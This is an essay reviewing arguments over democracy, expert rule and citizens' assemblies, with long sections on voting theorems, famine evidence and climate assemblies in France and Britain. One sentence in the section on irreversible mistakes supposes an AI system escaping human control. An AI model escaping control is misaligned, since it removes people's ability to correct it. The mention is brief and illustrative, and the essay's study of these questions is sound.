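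People with equal votes are still subject to one another's power. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund calls democracy "symmetrical subjection", meaning that nobody has legal power over you that you don't also have over them. This point separates Kolodny from Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who objects to domination, meaning exposure to interference that you don't control. By that definition, two neighbours beyond the reach of the law can dominate each other even though neither is the other's superior. Kolodny suggests that people who object to domination should care about subordination instead, and Pettit responds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026).

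Kolodny's complaint deserves more weight the steeper the hierarchy is. A second vote would raise a graduate's chance of deciding an American presidential election from about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 30 million. The owner of a large newspaper, or of a company that controls a powerful AI model, may stand much further above other citizens than a graduate with two votes would.

### The reply from results

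Richard Arneson, the leading philosopher on the other side, thinks democracy has no authority apart from what it achieves. In *Debate*, he holds that a democratic government is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative would. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* sets out one of his reasons in steps:

1. Only good results can justify a right that gives you significant power over other people's lives.
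2. A right to an equal say in government would give you such power.
3. So nobody can have that right regardless of the results.

For comparison, parents may decide where a child lives and goes to school, but they lose that authority if they use it cruelly, however much they value it.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan turns Estlund's question around and asks who gave each of his fellow voters a small share of authority over him. He says that people have a basic right to govern themselves but no basic right to govern others. He also denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, because his competence principle disqualifies incompetent people without entitling experts to rule.

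A reply to Christiano on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) accepts that all citizens have equal moral rights and that a government should not favour some people's interests over others', but denies that this implies equal political judgement. It argues that if everyone is biased, we should compare institutions and choose whichever does more for justice. It adds that if equal votes led to a climate policy that killed 100,000 more people than unequal votes would have, it would be fair to ask whether the people who died had been treated as equals.

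Estlund admits that anyone who defends democracy by appeal to equality, himself included, has to explain why equality should outweigh much better and more just decisions. Nearly everyone agrees that adults may deny children the vote, partly because children are less competent, so a large enough gap in competence between adults might matter too. Defenders of democracy can try to show that equality is worth the loss in the quality of decisions, or that democracy decides well enough to keep that loss small.

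Still, Arneson's first premise is more convincing for parents than for voters. One parent has great power over a child, while one voter has almost none over anybody, and every other adult has the same amount. A majority does have great power, and this needs to be justified by its results. But that only shows that what majorities may do should be limited, which Christiano accepts.

Brennan's reply is also weaker than it seems. Suppose 100 people vote and a test then excludes 60 of them. Each of the remaining 40 now has 2.5 per cent of the votes instead of 1 per cent, and their laws still bind all 100. Excluding incompetent voters transfers their power to the remaining voters, so Brennan does need to explain what entitles those voters to it. If the explanation is that they will govern better, he needs evidence, and he concedes that nobody has much.

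### People who have no vote

Arguments for equal votes explain when citizens must accept one another's decisions, but they do not justify harming outsiders. Suppose a town votes by 60 to 40 to dump its waste in a river. Because everyone had an equal vote, the minority may be obliged to accept the decision and help pay for the pipe, but the vote does not give the town a right to poison the village downstream, where nobody had a vote. A country that votes for cheap petrol is in much the same position, because its emissions also harm people who had no vote.

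People not yet born cannot have an equal say under any system. We can flood a coast where people will live in 2126, and they can do nothing to us. If ten experts decide instead of 50 million voters, the people of 2126 gain no power, and the 50 million lose theirs. This adds an inequality among the living without reducing the one between them and future people. So, as far as equality goes, the absence of future people is no reason to prefer a small group to a majority.

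A small group could still have a better claim if it protected future people more reliably. Arneson's approach is most persuasive here, because people who can't hold power can only hope that others will use it well. Courts choose a guardian for an orphaned baby by asking who will look after it, and nobody thinks this insults the baby. Kolodny's objection is also weaker across generations because, as Estlund reads him, hierarchy matters most among people who live together and feel its effects. But future people can have a guardian without anyone losing a vote. Germany's constitutional court protected young people's freedom without changing elections, and legislatures can also create institutions to speak for people not yet born.

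Foreigners exist and could vote, so their exclusion needs a different explanation. Christiano argues that equal votes best suit a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's basic interests depend on the same institutions as everyone else's, so people have roughly equal stakes in what those institutions do. He thinks many states come close to this but the world as a whole does not yet. He still believes that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States, for now through fair negotiation between representative governments. But a small island state threatened by rising seas has little to bargain with in such negotiations.

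A broader rule would give a vote to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that this would let almost everybody in the world vote on almost everything. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. A 20-year-old has more at stake in the climate of 2080 than an 80-year-old, so she might get more votes on climate policy. But the 80-year-old may have more at stake in the price of heating this winter. People would disagree about how to compare these stakes, and Christiano could reply that such disagreement is why they should have equal votes.

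### Consent to a shared risk

If policies on dangers that affect everyone required everyone's consent, a single person could block any of them, including one meant to reduce the danger. Taxing carbon imposes costs on drivers who objected, and not taxing it exposes other people to floods they never agreed to. When every option imposes something on someone, people can't rely on everyone's consent to decide and need a fair way to choose.

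Consent matters more when a few people create a new, avoidable danger for everyone else. A company that builds an AI model capable of causing a catastrophe is closer to a surgeon who operates without asking. Brennan imagines a doctor who chooses a drug by having a witch doctor read alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be right, because the method was reckless. Brennan uses the story against careless voters, but it applies equally to careless AI developers. Careful developers would avoid this criticism, but they would still be endangering people without their consent.

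Individual vetoes are a poor answer here too, because sick people who might have benefited from the technology would have a complaint if one objector could stop it. It is more reasonable for the public to decide before the danger exists, since a later vote could not undo a catastrophe. That may also be a reason to require more than a bare majority, though neither an early vote nor a larger majority guarantees that the public will choose wisely.

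### What the yellow vests objected to

The claim that imposed policies provoke resistance is separate from any claim about legitimacy, because people sometimes rebel against legitimate governments and obey illegitimate ones. Supporting it requires evidence about how people behave.

The usual example is France in 2018. In late 2017 its elected parliament approved a carbon tax rising from 44.60 euros a tonne in 2018 to 86.20 euros in 2022. The January 2019 increase, together with a separate one for diesel, would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 2.9 cents to a litre of petrol. On 17 November 2018 nearly 290,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts, wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry. The government abandoned the increase in early December.

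Those protesters amounted to about 0.6 per cent of registered voters, and they overturned a law that the voters' representatives had passed. Anyone who values equal votes might find that troubling, although polls at the time found roughly seven in ten French people supported or sympathised with the movement.

Pierre Boyer and colleagues (2020), in "Les déterminants de la mobilisation des Gilets jaunes", found that dependence on driving helped explain where people mobilised for the Yellow Vest protests. Longer commutes and a recent cut in the speed limit on country roads both mattered. For "Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion" (2022), Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people in early 2019 about a new carbon tax that would return its revenue equally to every adult. Around 70 per cent of respondents opposed it and only 10 per cent approved. The researchers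 estimated that about 70 per cent of people would have gained money from it, but only 14 per cent expected to. Many also thought it would hurt the poor and do little for the environment. Opponents who were told they would gain tended not to believe it.

In a companion article, the same researchers found majority support for stricter environmental standards and green investment, so most people were not rejecting climate policy in general. They objected to the tax's expected cost and apparent unfairness, and they didn't trust what they heard about it. Many yellow vests also came to demand a right for citizens to call referendums, which suggests that they also cared about having a say. But these studies did not compare a tax imposed by parliament with the same tax after a public vote, so they can't show how much a say would have helped.

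Switzerland's experience suggests that a vote does not make an unwelcome charge acceptable. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, subsidised new heating systems and contained no new taxes.

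## The case that democracies correct their mistakes

An equal vote may give a government the right to rule even if it governs only moderately well. Many defenders of democracy also argue that it produces good results. Some think large, varied groups usually judge better than small ones, however clever their members. Others expect majorities to make plenty of mistakes, and value democracy because it finds and corrects them. Switzerland's two climate votes are the kind of case they mean.

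### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting the judgment of large groups in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct answer, and that their errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't make the others more or less likely to be wrong. Condorcet proved that the majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

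Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. In a group of 1,001, small differences between voters matter enormously:

| Chance that each voter is right | Chance that the majority of 1,001 is right |
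|---|---|
| 49% | about 26% |
| 51% | about 74% |
| 55% | over 99.9% |

An expert who is right nine times out of ten would be right less often than the majority in the bottom row, but much more often than the majorities in the other rows. If Caplan is right that voters' errors about economics run in one direction, the top row may describe them best, and a bigger electorate would make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

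Voters also rarely judge independently. Suppose each voter is right 55 per cent of the time when thinking alone, but one in ten copies a popular commentator. When the commentator is wrong, the share of voters who choose correctly falls to 0.9 × 55, or 49.5 per cent. The majority in a very large electorate will then almost certainly be wrong too, which makes it right only about as often as the commentator.

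People can make the same mistake without copying anyone. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of a jury, and of many expert panels, rely on one shared body of evidence. Extra jurors help to correct misreadings of that evidence, but they can't help if it is misleading. If the evidence points the wrong way in a fifth of cases, a million careful jurors will still be wrong in about a fifth of them. The majority of three people with separate sources, each wrong in a fifth of cases, would be wrong in only about a tenth. A committee of experts who trained together and use the same models has this problem as much as an electorate does.

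Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. A televised debate about a carbon price, for example, may teach viewers a lot, but it also exposes them all to the same misleading statistic.

### Landemore and the Hong-Page theorem

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that democracy is likely to decide better than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. In *Why the Many*, she explains this mainly by cognitive diversity, meaning that people see and approach problems differently. She reasons that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need. The safest course is to include everyone, either directly or, as she now prefers, through assemblies chosen by lot.

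Much of her argument depends on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page, two American social scientists, published in 2004. A small example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how it works. Two designers each try to improve a carbon price, starting from one of four designs worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ana can turn the 25-point design into the 50-point one, and the 75-point design into the 100-point one. Ben can only turn the 50-point design into the 75-point one. Averaged over the four starting points, Ana finishes with 75 points and Ben with about 69. If they take turns, they reach 100 from any starting point. Two copies of Ana would still get stuck at 50, so Ana gains more from working with Ben than with another Ana.

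Hong and Page proved a general version of this and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". They also simulated 6,840 simple rules for finding the highest of 2,000 values. A team of ten rules chosen at random did better than a team of the ten rules that did best on their own.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. She shows that the theorem is false as published, because it needs the further condition that no two solutions are equally good. She finds it true but trivial once that condition is added. She illustrates this with a die whose faces stand for six problem-solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team containing all six. If you throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, you get fifty copies of the single best one. The theorem therefore compares a team containing every solver, including the best,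 with a team made up only of copies of the best solver.

In their theorem, Hong and Page assume that clones of a problem solver achieve no more than the original. That is reasonable for computer programs, since identical copies would repeat the same work, but ten people would divide it. Landemore has described the theorem as showing that a random group can beat "a bunch of Einsteins". As Romaniega objects, the claim that many Einsteins are no better than one is an assumption of the theorem, not a finding.

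Other assumptions fit politics badly. Everyone must agree on which solutions are better, and nobody may ever make a solution worse. Under these conditions, a large enough group always agrees unanimously on the correct answer, unlike a parliament. The conditions also can't all hold in a yes-or-no referendum. Every solver must sometimes fail, and with two options that means getting stuck on the worse one. Everyone would then get stuck on the same option, so nobody could move the group to the better one. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions that allow for disagreement. He draws no social lesson from it and claims only that the choice of assumptions determines the result.

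The simulation is more interesting because its result followed less directly from its assumptions. When Thompson repeated it, the random teams won again, but teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that randomness, which often helps computer searches, explained the result. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2018 that a better measure of diversity does predict which teams succeed. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) then varied the problem. Random teams won when the values were scattered without a pattern, and experts tended to win when what they learned in one place was useful in another.

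*Revisiting Plato's Cave* (Landemore and Sakai, 2024) reviewed this literature and concluded that it generally supports wider participation but also supports bringing experts back in some contexts. Climate policy seems to include some problems that suit experts and others that suit wider participation. Physicists' knowledge of one decade's warming carries over to the next, while few people can predict how drivers will react to a new charge. The models are a good reason to put a bus driver on a panel of economists, but they don't show that 30 million voters would do better than that panel.

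### Popper, Dewey and Anderson on finding errors

The other defence of democracy holds even if majorities are unwise. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato had misled political thought by asking who should rule. Any answer will sometimes put fools or villains in charge, so Popper thought it more useful to ask how a country can limit the damage they do. For him, the mark of a democracy is that people can remove their government without bloodshed. He also preferred small reforms to sweeping ones, because people can tell when a small reform has failed and undo it.

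Dewey treated policies as experiments that people should revise in the light of their results. Anderson (2006), in *The Epistemology of Democracy*, prefers this approach to the theorems of Condorcet and of Hong and Page because it accounts for people's varied experience, for discussion as well as voting, and for feedback through elections and protests. In one of her examples, from Bina Agarwal's research, the village groups that managed local forests in India and Nepal had few women members. Women collected most of the firewood, so the groups made rules without most of the people who best knew what the forest could supply.

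Festenstein observes in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* that followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls have resisted this kind of argument for democracy because they want to keep politics and truth apart. But correcting errors requires only modest agreement about what is true. For example, villagers who disagree about the ideal rule for using a forest can still agree that they have run out of firewood.

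In a working democracy, several groups have reasons to report failure. Opposition parties want to replace the government, journalists want a story, and people harmed by a policy can go to court. Lazar and Wallace give an example from British Columbia. While fighting wildfires, the provincial government ignored the expertise of the Tsilhqot'in Nation, an Indigenous people with long experience of managing fire. The Tsilhqot'in pressed the government to answer for this, and the province moved towards sharing emergency planning with First Nations and local governments. Lazar and Wallace admit that the new arrangement is untested.

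A government can change a policy without correcting a mistake, however. Canada's government responded to public anger, as Popper would have wanted, when it dropped the household carbon price, but most families probably lost money as a result. Democracies that learn from experience tend to respond first to what people feel first, and people feel a fuel charge long before any benefit from lower emissions.

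### Famine and hunger

The best-known evidence that democracies correct their mistakes comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. India has had severe droughts since independence, but no famine on that scale. During the 1973 drought in the state of Maharashtra, the authorities quickly gave about five million people paid work so that they could buy food.

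China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials had greatly exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, so the central government thought it had far more grain than it did and kept taking food from starving villages. Sen argued that with no opposition party or free press, nobody could force the leadership to acknowledge the famine.

Critics have found exceptions. Olivier Rubin's "The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection" (2009) examines the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. None of these disasters approached the scale of the famines of 1943 or 1959, so a defender of Sen can say they were not "substantial", but Sen's claim then depends heavily on how that word is defined. Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful than other countries, which would protect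 them from famine anyway.

Sen himself emphasised a more serious limitation. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it meant nearly four million extra deaths a year. Every eight years or so, these added up to more deaths than the Chinese famine had caused. Chronic malnutrition kills people a few at a time, so it seldom makes the news or ruins a minister's career the way a famine does. Climate change brings both sudden disasters and gradual harm, so a democracy may respond well to a flood and still do little about the warming that makes floods worse.

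### China's one-child and zero-COVID policies

An expert strongly influenced China's one-child policy, which began around 1980. Lazar and Wallace recount how Song Jian, a rocket scientist, argued that without it the country would face disastrous overpopulation. Officials enforced the policy with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s.

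By the early 1990s China's fertility rate was below 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable in the long run. Yet the government did not let all couples have two children until 2016. One reason was that its own penalties had made its birth counts unreliable. Local officials could lose promotions for allowing too many births, so they had a motive to hide babies. When the 2000 census implied only 1.2 children per woman, the authorities assumed that many births were missing and kept planning with a figure of about 1.8.

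India tried coercion too, and stopped much sooner. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. In the year to March 1977, the government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Gandhi then called an election and lost badly, especially in the northern states where the sterilisation campaign had been harshest. Her defeat ended the worst of the coercion within two years of its start. But she had chosen to hold that election, and a more cautious ruler might have put it off.

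China's zero-COVID policy is a harder case because it worked at first. From early 2020 the government tried to stop every outbreak with testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and for two years it kept deaths far below American levels. The Omicron variant then spread too easily to contain. Shanghai's 25 million residents spent about two months under lockdown in spring 2022. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable that May, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media.

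China's government abandoned most of its COVID-19 restrictions on 7 December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. It was winter, and only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died over the next two months. New Zealand had also begun by eliminating the virus, but its government announced in October 2021 that it would give up that goal, and kept many restrictions while people were getting vaccinated. But more than a million people died of COVID-19 in the United States, where voters and journalists were free to complain throughout.

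Democracies can also be slow to correct their mistakes. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws that lasted from 1907 into the 1970s. Most of the victims were poor, disabled or confined in institutions, so politicians had little to fear from them. Elections correct mistakes fastest when the people who suffer are numerous and can vote, so they offer less protection to people who live abroad or have not been born.

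### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Correcting mistakes quickly helps only if the harm isn't already permanent. Suppose that experts choose the wrong policy 10 per cent of the time and take 20 years to correct it, while voters choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time and take four years. Experts then cause an expected 0.1 × 20 = 2 years of harm per decision and voters cause 0.25 × 4 = 1, so voters do better despite making more mistakes. But if a wrong choice immediately causes permanent harm, experts do better, because their chance of causing it is 10 per cent and voters' is 25 per cent.

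The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on when the harm becomes permanent. If that takes ten years, the voters change course in time and the experts don't, so the chance of permanent harm is zero under the voters and still 10 per cent under the experts. Climate change is often closer to this slower harm. A government that wastes four years can't undo that period's emissions, but it can still prevent most of the later damage. An AI system that escaped human control might leave no time for a vote.

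Lazar and Wallace reply that irreversible decisions are common, since traffic policies and military actions also cause deaths that nobody can reverse. That is true, but the worry is about mistakes that a country can't later correct, and it can still change a bad speed limit. Popper's preference for small steps is more useful here, because people who are unsure can favour the choice they could reverse. For example, a government can lift a pause in AI development next year, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This rule can't settle every case, because delay also does permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a new medicine arrives.

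Giving experts power can also be irreversible, because rulers who control the courts and the army may never have to leave. The calculation assumed that someone would eventually correct the experts. Suppose instead that letting them rule alone creates a separate risk of permanent misrule, which would be as bad as the disaster they are meant to prevent. If that risk is above about 17 per cent, the experts' total risk exceeds the voters' 25 per cent. This objection counts heavily against emergency rulers and much less against an independent agency, whose powers a legislature can take back.

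### Can a small expert community judge extreme risks?

The sum also assumed that experts make fewer mistakes. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt this for existential risk. The researchers who study it are few, cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and depend on a handful of very rich donors. According to Cremer and Kemp, the most influential of them also share unusual values. They want humanity to reach the highest possible level of technology, and they care above all about the enormous number of happy beings who might then exist.

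These values affect what counts as a danger. Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". If people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major new technology, that would count in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably disagree. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they think it is reckless to rely on one view alone when so much is uncertain.

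Cremer and Kemp also worry about response risk, the danger that measures against a threat will themselves cause harm. For example, fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had greater emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the disaster. The study is suggestive, but governments that adopt such powers may differ from others in ways that also increase deaths.

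As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose putting plans for reducing extreme risks before citizens, whom they expect to act as a fail-safe. Hardly any voter would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in humanity's chance of settling the galaxy, though some expected-value calculations would justify it. Cremer and Kemp also argue that democratic groups will judge more accurately, but this argument relies on Hong, Page and Landemore, so the objections to the theorem apply to it too. The fail-safe argument doesn't depend on the theorem, only on ordinary people refusing to be sacrificed.

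Their judgement of the experts has a mixed record. Their complaint that the field put speculative dangers from AI ahead of better-documented ones such as climate change looks less persuasive now that the heads of a leading AI company are asking for limits. They also complained that the field preferred research on safe AI to slowing AI down, and that criticism has held up better.

Public caution can itself be a mistake. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think citizens are far too afraid of nuclear power. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023, while still burning coal.

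## The case for citizens' assemblies and a voice for future people

Most people form their views on nuclear power, carbon prices and similar subjects with little time or reason to study them. Brennan and Caplan argue that ordinary people should therefore have less say. Supporters of citizens' assemblies blame elections instead. They expect the same people to decide well if a few hundred of them are chosen by lottery and given real responsibility, good information and several months to think.

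### Replacing elections with a lottery

The American philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued in "Against Elections" (2014) that voters can keep politicians honest by dismissing those who govern badly, but only if they know what their representatives have done. If they don't, companies and rich donors can shape policy without any politician losing a seat. In *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (2025), he complains that the interests of wealthy donors dominate both main American parties.

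Guerrero calls his alternative lottocracy. It would have 20 legislatures of 450 members, each covering a single subject such as trade or health care, as Greene (2026) explains in *Lottocracy*. A lottery would pick 3,000 new members a year, according to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, which implies three-year terms. On UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast*, Guerrero says members would hear from experts, campaigners and people with a stake in the subject before developing an agenda and policies.

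Landemore's *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) is just as radical. She wants a large assembly chosen by lot to make the laws, with fairly frequent referendums and no elected politicians. She writes in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* that elections favour people who are rich, well connected and confident, and leave out those she calls "the shy".

Members chosen by lot don't have to win another election, so they can back a policy whose benefits arrive in 2050 without risking their jobs. They also have far more reason to study the issue than ordinary voters do, because each member's vote is more likely to decide the outcome. In an assembly of 151, a member has about a 1 in 15 chance of casting the deciding vote if each of the other 150 is equally likely to vote either way.

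Lobbyists would have no campaigns to fund and couldn't cultivate assembly members years in advance. But they could offer members jobs afterwards, and a shopkeeper with no political career to return to might find that hard to refuse. Nobody knows how well members would resist, because few assemblies have had enough power to make corrupting them worthwhile.

### How an assembly works

Organisers usually begin by writing to a large random sample of households. For Climate Assembly UK, four-fifths of the letters went to random addresses and the rest to the most deprived areas, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. From those who replied, the organisers chose 108 members who together matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, type of area and concern about climate change.

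This matching, called stratified selection, corrects for some kinds of people volunteering more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places and 700 of them have degrees, although only 40 per cent of the population does. A simple lottery would pick about 70 graduates. Organisers instead draw 40 names from the 700 graduates and 60 from the other 300, which makes each non-graduate volunteer 3.5 times as likely as a graduate to get a place.

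Organisers can only correct for traits they measure. People willing to give up six weekends may be more public-spirited than neighbours of the same age and education. This is a version of Estlund's demographic objection. Asking about climate concern was sensible, since worried people are probably keener to join a climate assembly.

Members then hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups. In Britain, facilitators guided these discussions to help everyone take part, while the French groups had none. British members mostly voted on options that experts had prepared. French members wrote their own measures with help from experts and lawyers, and voted on them in 43 blocks at the final session.

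### The French and British climate assemblies

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French convention after the yellow vest protests. He promised to send its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to turn them directly into regulations. The British assembly had a more modest purpose. Six parliamentary committees wanted its results to inform their scrutiny of the government, according to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*. Mellier and Wilson (2020), in *Getting Climate Citizens’ Assemblies Right*, compared the two:

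| | French convention | Climate Assembly UK |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice | Reach net zero by 2050 |
| Members | 150 | 108 |
| Dates | October 2019 to June 2020 | January to May 2020 |
| Budget | 5.4 million euros | 520,000 pounds |
| Result | 149 measures | More than 50 recommendations |

The French convention cost 36,000 euros per member and the British one about 4,800 pounds. Foundations paid 77 per cent of the British budget, which led Mellier and Wilson to question how committed the government was.

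French members proposed compulsory energy renovation of homes, a ban on advertising heavily polluting goods, and a new crime of "ecocide" for severe environmental damage. Many measures won over 95 per cent support. A lower motorway speed limit got only 60 per cent, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*. Most of the experts who addressed the members recommended a carbon tax. A small majority of members at first supported one privately, but the convention refused to propose a national one.

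Macron accepted 146 of the convention's 149 measures, according to the IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France*. DW reported that the resulting climate bill contained about 40 per cent of them as it headed to parliament in 2021. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) later looked beyond that bill in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* and found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations as written and another 51 per cent in modified form. Ethan Porter overstates the result in *Policy by the People* when he says almost all of them became law.

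Some modifications made a measure much weaker. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended only three routes from Paris's Orly airport. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulations. According to Carbone 4, members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had carried out their proposals.

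The convention still seems to have changed policy. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its recommendations had not been part of political debate before it met. The British assembly's influence is harder to trace. The government had not committed to any of the assembly's recommendations by November 2020. Chris Stark, then chief executive of the Climate Change Committee, said the committee would draw on assembly members' views in its advice on the sixth carbon budget, according to Icon's *UK’s first Citizens’ Climate Assembly publishes final report*. Parliament adopted that budget in 2021, but the committee might well have recommended the same target without the assembly.

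*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer 2026) reports a comparison of 488 recommendations from six West European climate assemblies with existing government policy. About two-thirds of the recommendations were more ambitious than the policy, and only one was less ambitious. However, people asked to propose climate solutions are unlikely to propose doing less. The British assembly's vote on timing is better evidence that members think for themselves. Climate Assembly UK records that they declined to endorse either of two proposals for reaching net zero before 2050.

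Ambitious proposals seldom had much effect. Pfeffer found that assemblies usually failed to change government decisions, and succeeded mainly where political leaders gave them authority and actively supported them. This weakens the case for using assemblies to bypass reluctant politicians.

### Learning and patience

In 2006, Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer ran an experiment in which twelve members of the US Congress discussed immigration policy online with randomly chosen groups of their constituents. "Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics" (2011) reports that people who got this opportunity learned more about the subject than those who didn't, mainly because they paid more attention to it outside the sessions. People who had known little about politics beforehand were just as able to learn. The result supports the view that many people are ignorant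 because they have no reason to learn, though knowing more facts does not guarantee a better decision.

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues came closer to testing patience in "Negotiating with the Future" (2017). Groups of three students in Japan chose between a larger and a smaller payment, and taking the larger one left less for the groups that followed. Only 28 per cent of groups chose the smaller payment. When the researchers asked one of the three to speak for the later groups, the share rose to 60 per cent. The stakes were small and the later groups were other students, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would vote on a fuel tax. But it suggests that asking someone to speak for future people can change what a group decides.

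Assemblies might also make the wider public more willing to accept climate policy. Polls in 2020 found that most French people had heard of the convention and approved of its main proposals, except the lower speed limit. But Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy*, concluded that the convention failed to generate significant public support. Both findings could be right, because Douenne and Fabre had found majority support for stricter environmental standards before the convention met.

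Pfeffer also describes survey experiments in the United States and Germany on support for a carbon tax. People were more likely to support a costly tax when they heard that a citizens' assembly backed it, but an endorsement from the government or an environmental group worked about as well. Scientists' endorsements had the largest average effect, so an expensive assembly may be a poor way to persuade people who aren't in it.

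### Hungary, Wales and Finland

Several countries have appointed an official to speak for future people. Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and chose Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. He could investigate complaints, comment on draft laws and take part in court cases. After one investigation, his office criticised the permits for a large straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards. The developers never built it, though local winemakers and UNESCO's World Heritage Committee had also objected.

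The office lost its independence in January 2012, under the new constitution that Viktor Orbán's government had passed. Fülöp became a deputy to a single general ombudsman and resigned later that year. The deputy's post survived, but most of the formal powers could be used only if its holder persuaded the chief ombudsman to use them. Israel's commissioner for future generations, who could demand time to examine bills, lasted only one term, from 2001 to 2006.

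Wales has given its commissioner less power. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review their work and make recommendations but can't block a decision. When campaigners tried to use the Act to stop a school closure, a High Court judge found its duties too general to enforce in that way.

The best-known case is a motorway that the Welsh government planned to build around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, but a planning inspector recommended it after a public inquiry. First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled the road in 2019. He said the government could not afford it, and that he would have refused it because of the environmental damage even if the money had been available. Howe may have influenced his view of the environmental damage, but the cost alone gave him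 enough reason to cancel the road.

Finland relies on elected politicians. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Seventeen members of parliament study long-run trends and respond to a report on the future that the government produces each term. The committee seldom handles bills, so it is hard to find a law that it changed. It gives some politicians time to think beyond the next election, although they still need votes to keep their seats.

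### John and MacAskill's proposals

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill conclude from the Hungarian and Israeli cases that bodies with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. They therefore propose three milder reforms that they think governments could adopt now.

- Independent research institutes inside government would report on long-run trends and the likely effects of policy.
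- A permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 people chosen by lot would advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years and earn roughly what national legislators do.
- Legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years.

Research institutes have the best record. The US Office of Technology Assessment produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. According to an analysis cited by John and MacAskill, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed it anyway, so even a body that only gives advice may not last.

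The impact statements would not discount a benefit just because it comes later. This would make a great difference, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a benefit in 100 years counts for only about a nineteenth of the same benefit today. In the strictest version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the future harm they expected their bill to cause. Legislators who wanted to avoid the premium would have a strong incentive to find an optimistic forecaster.

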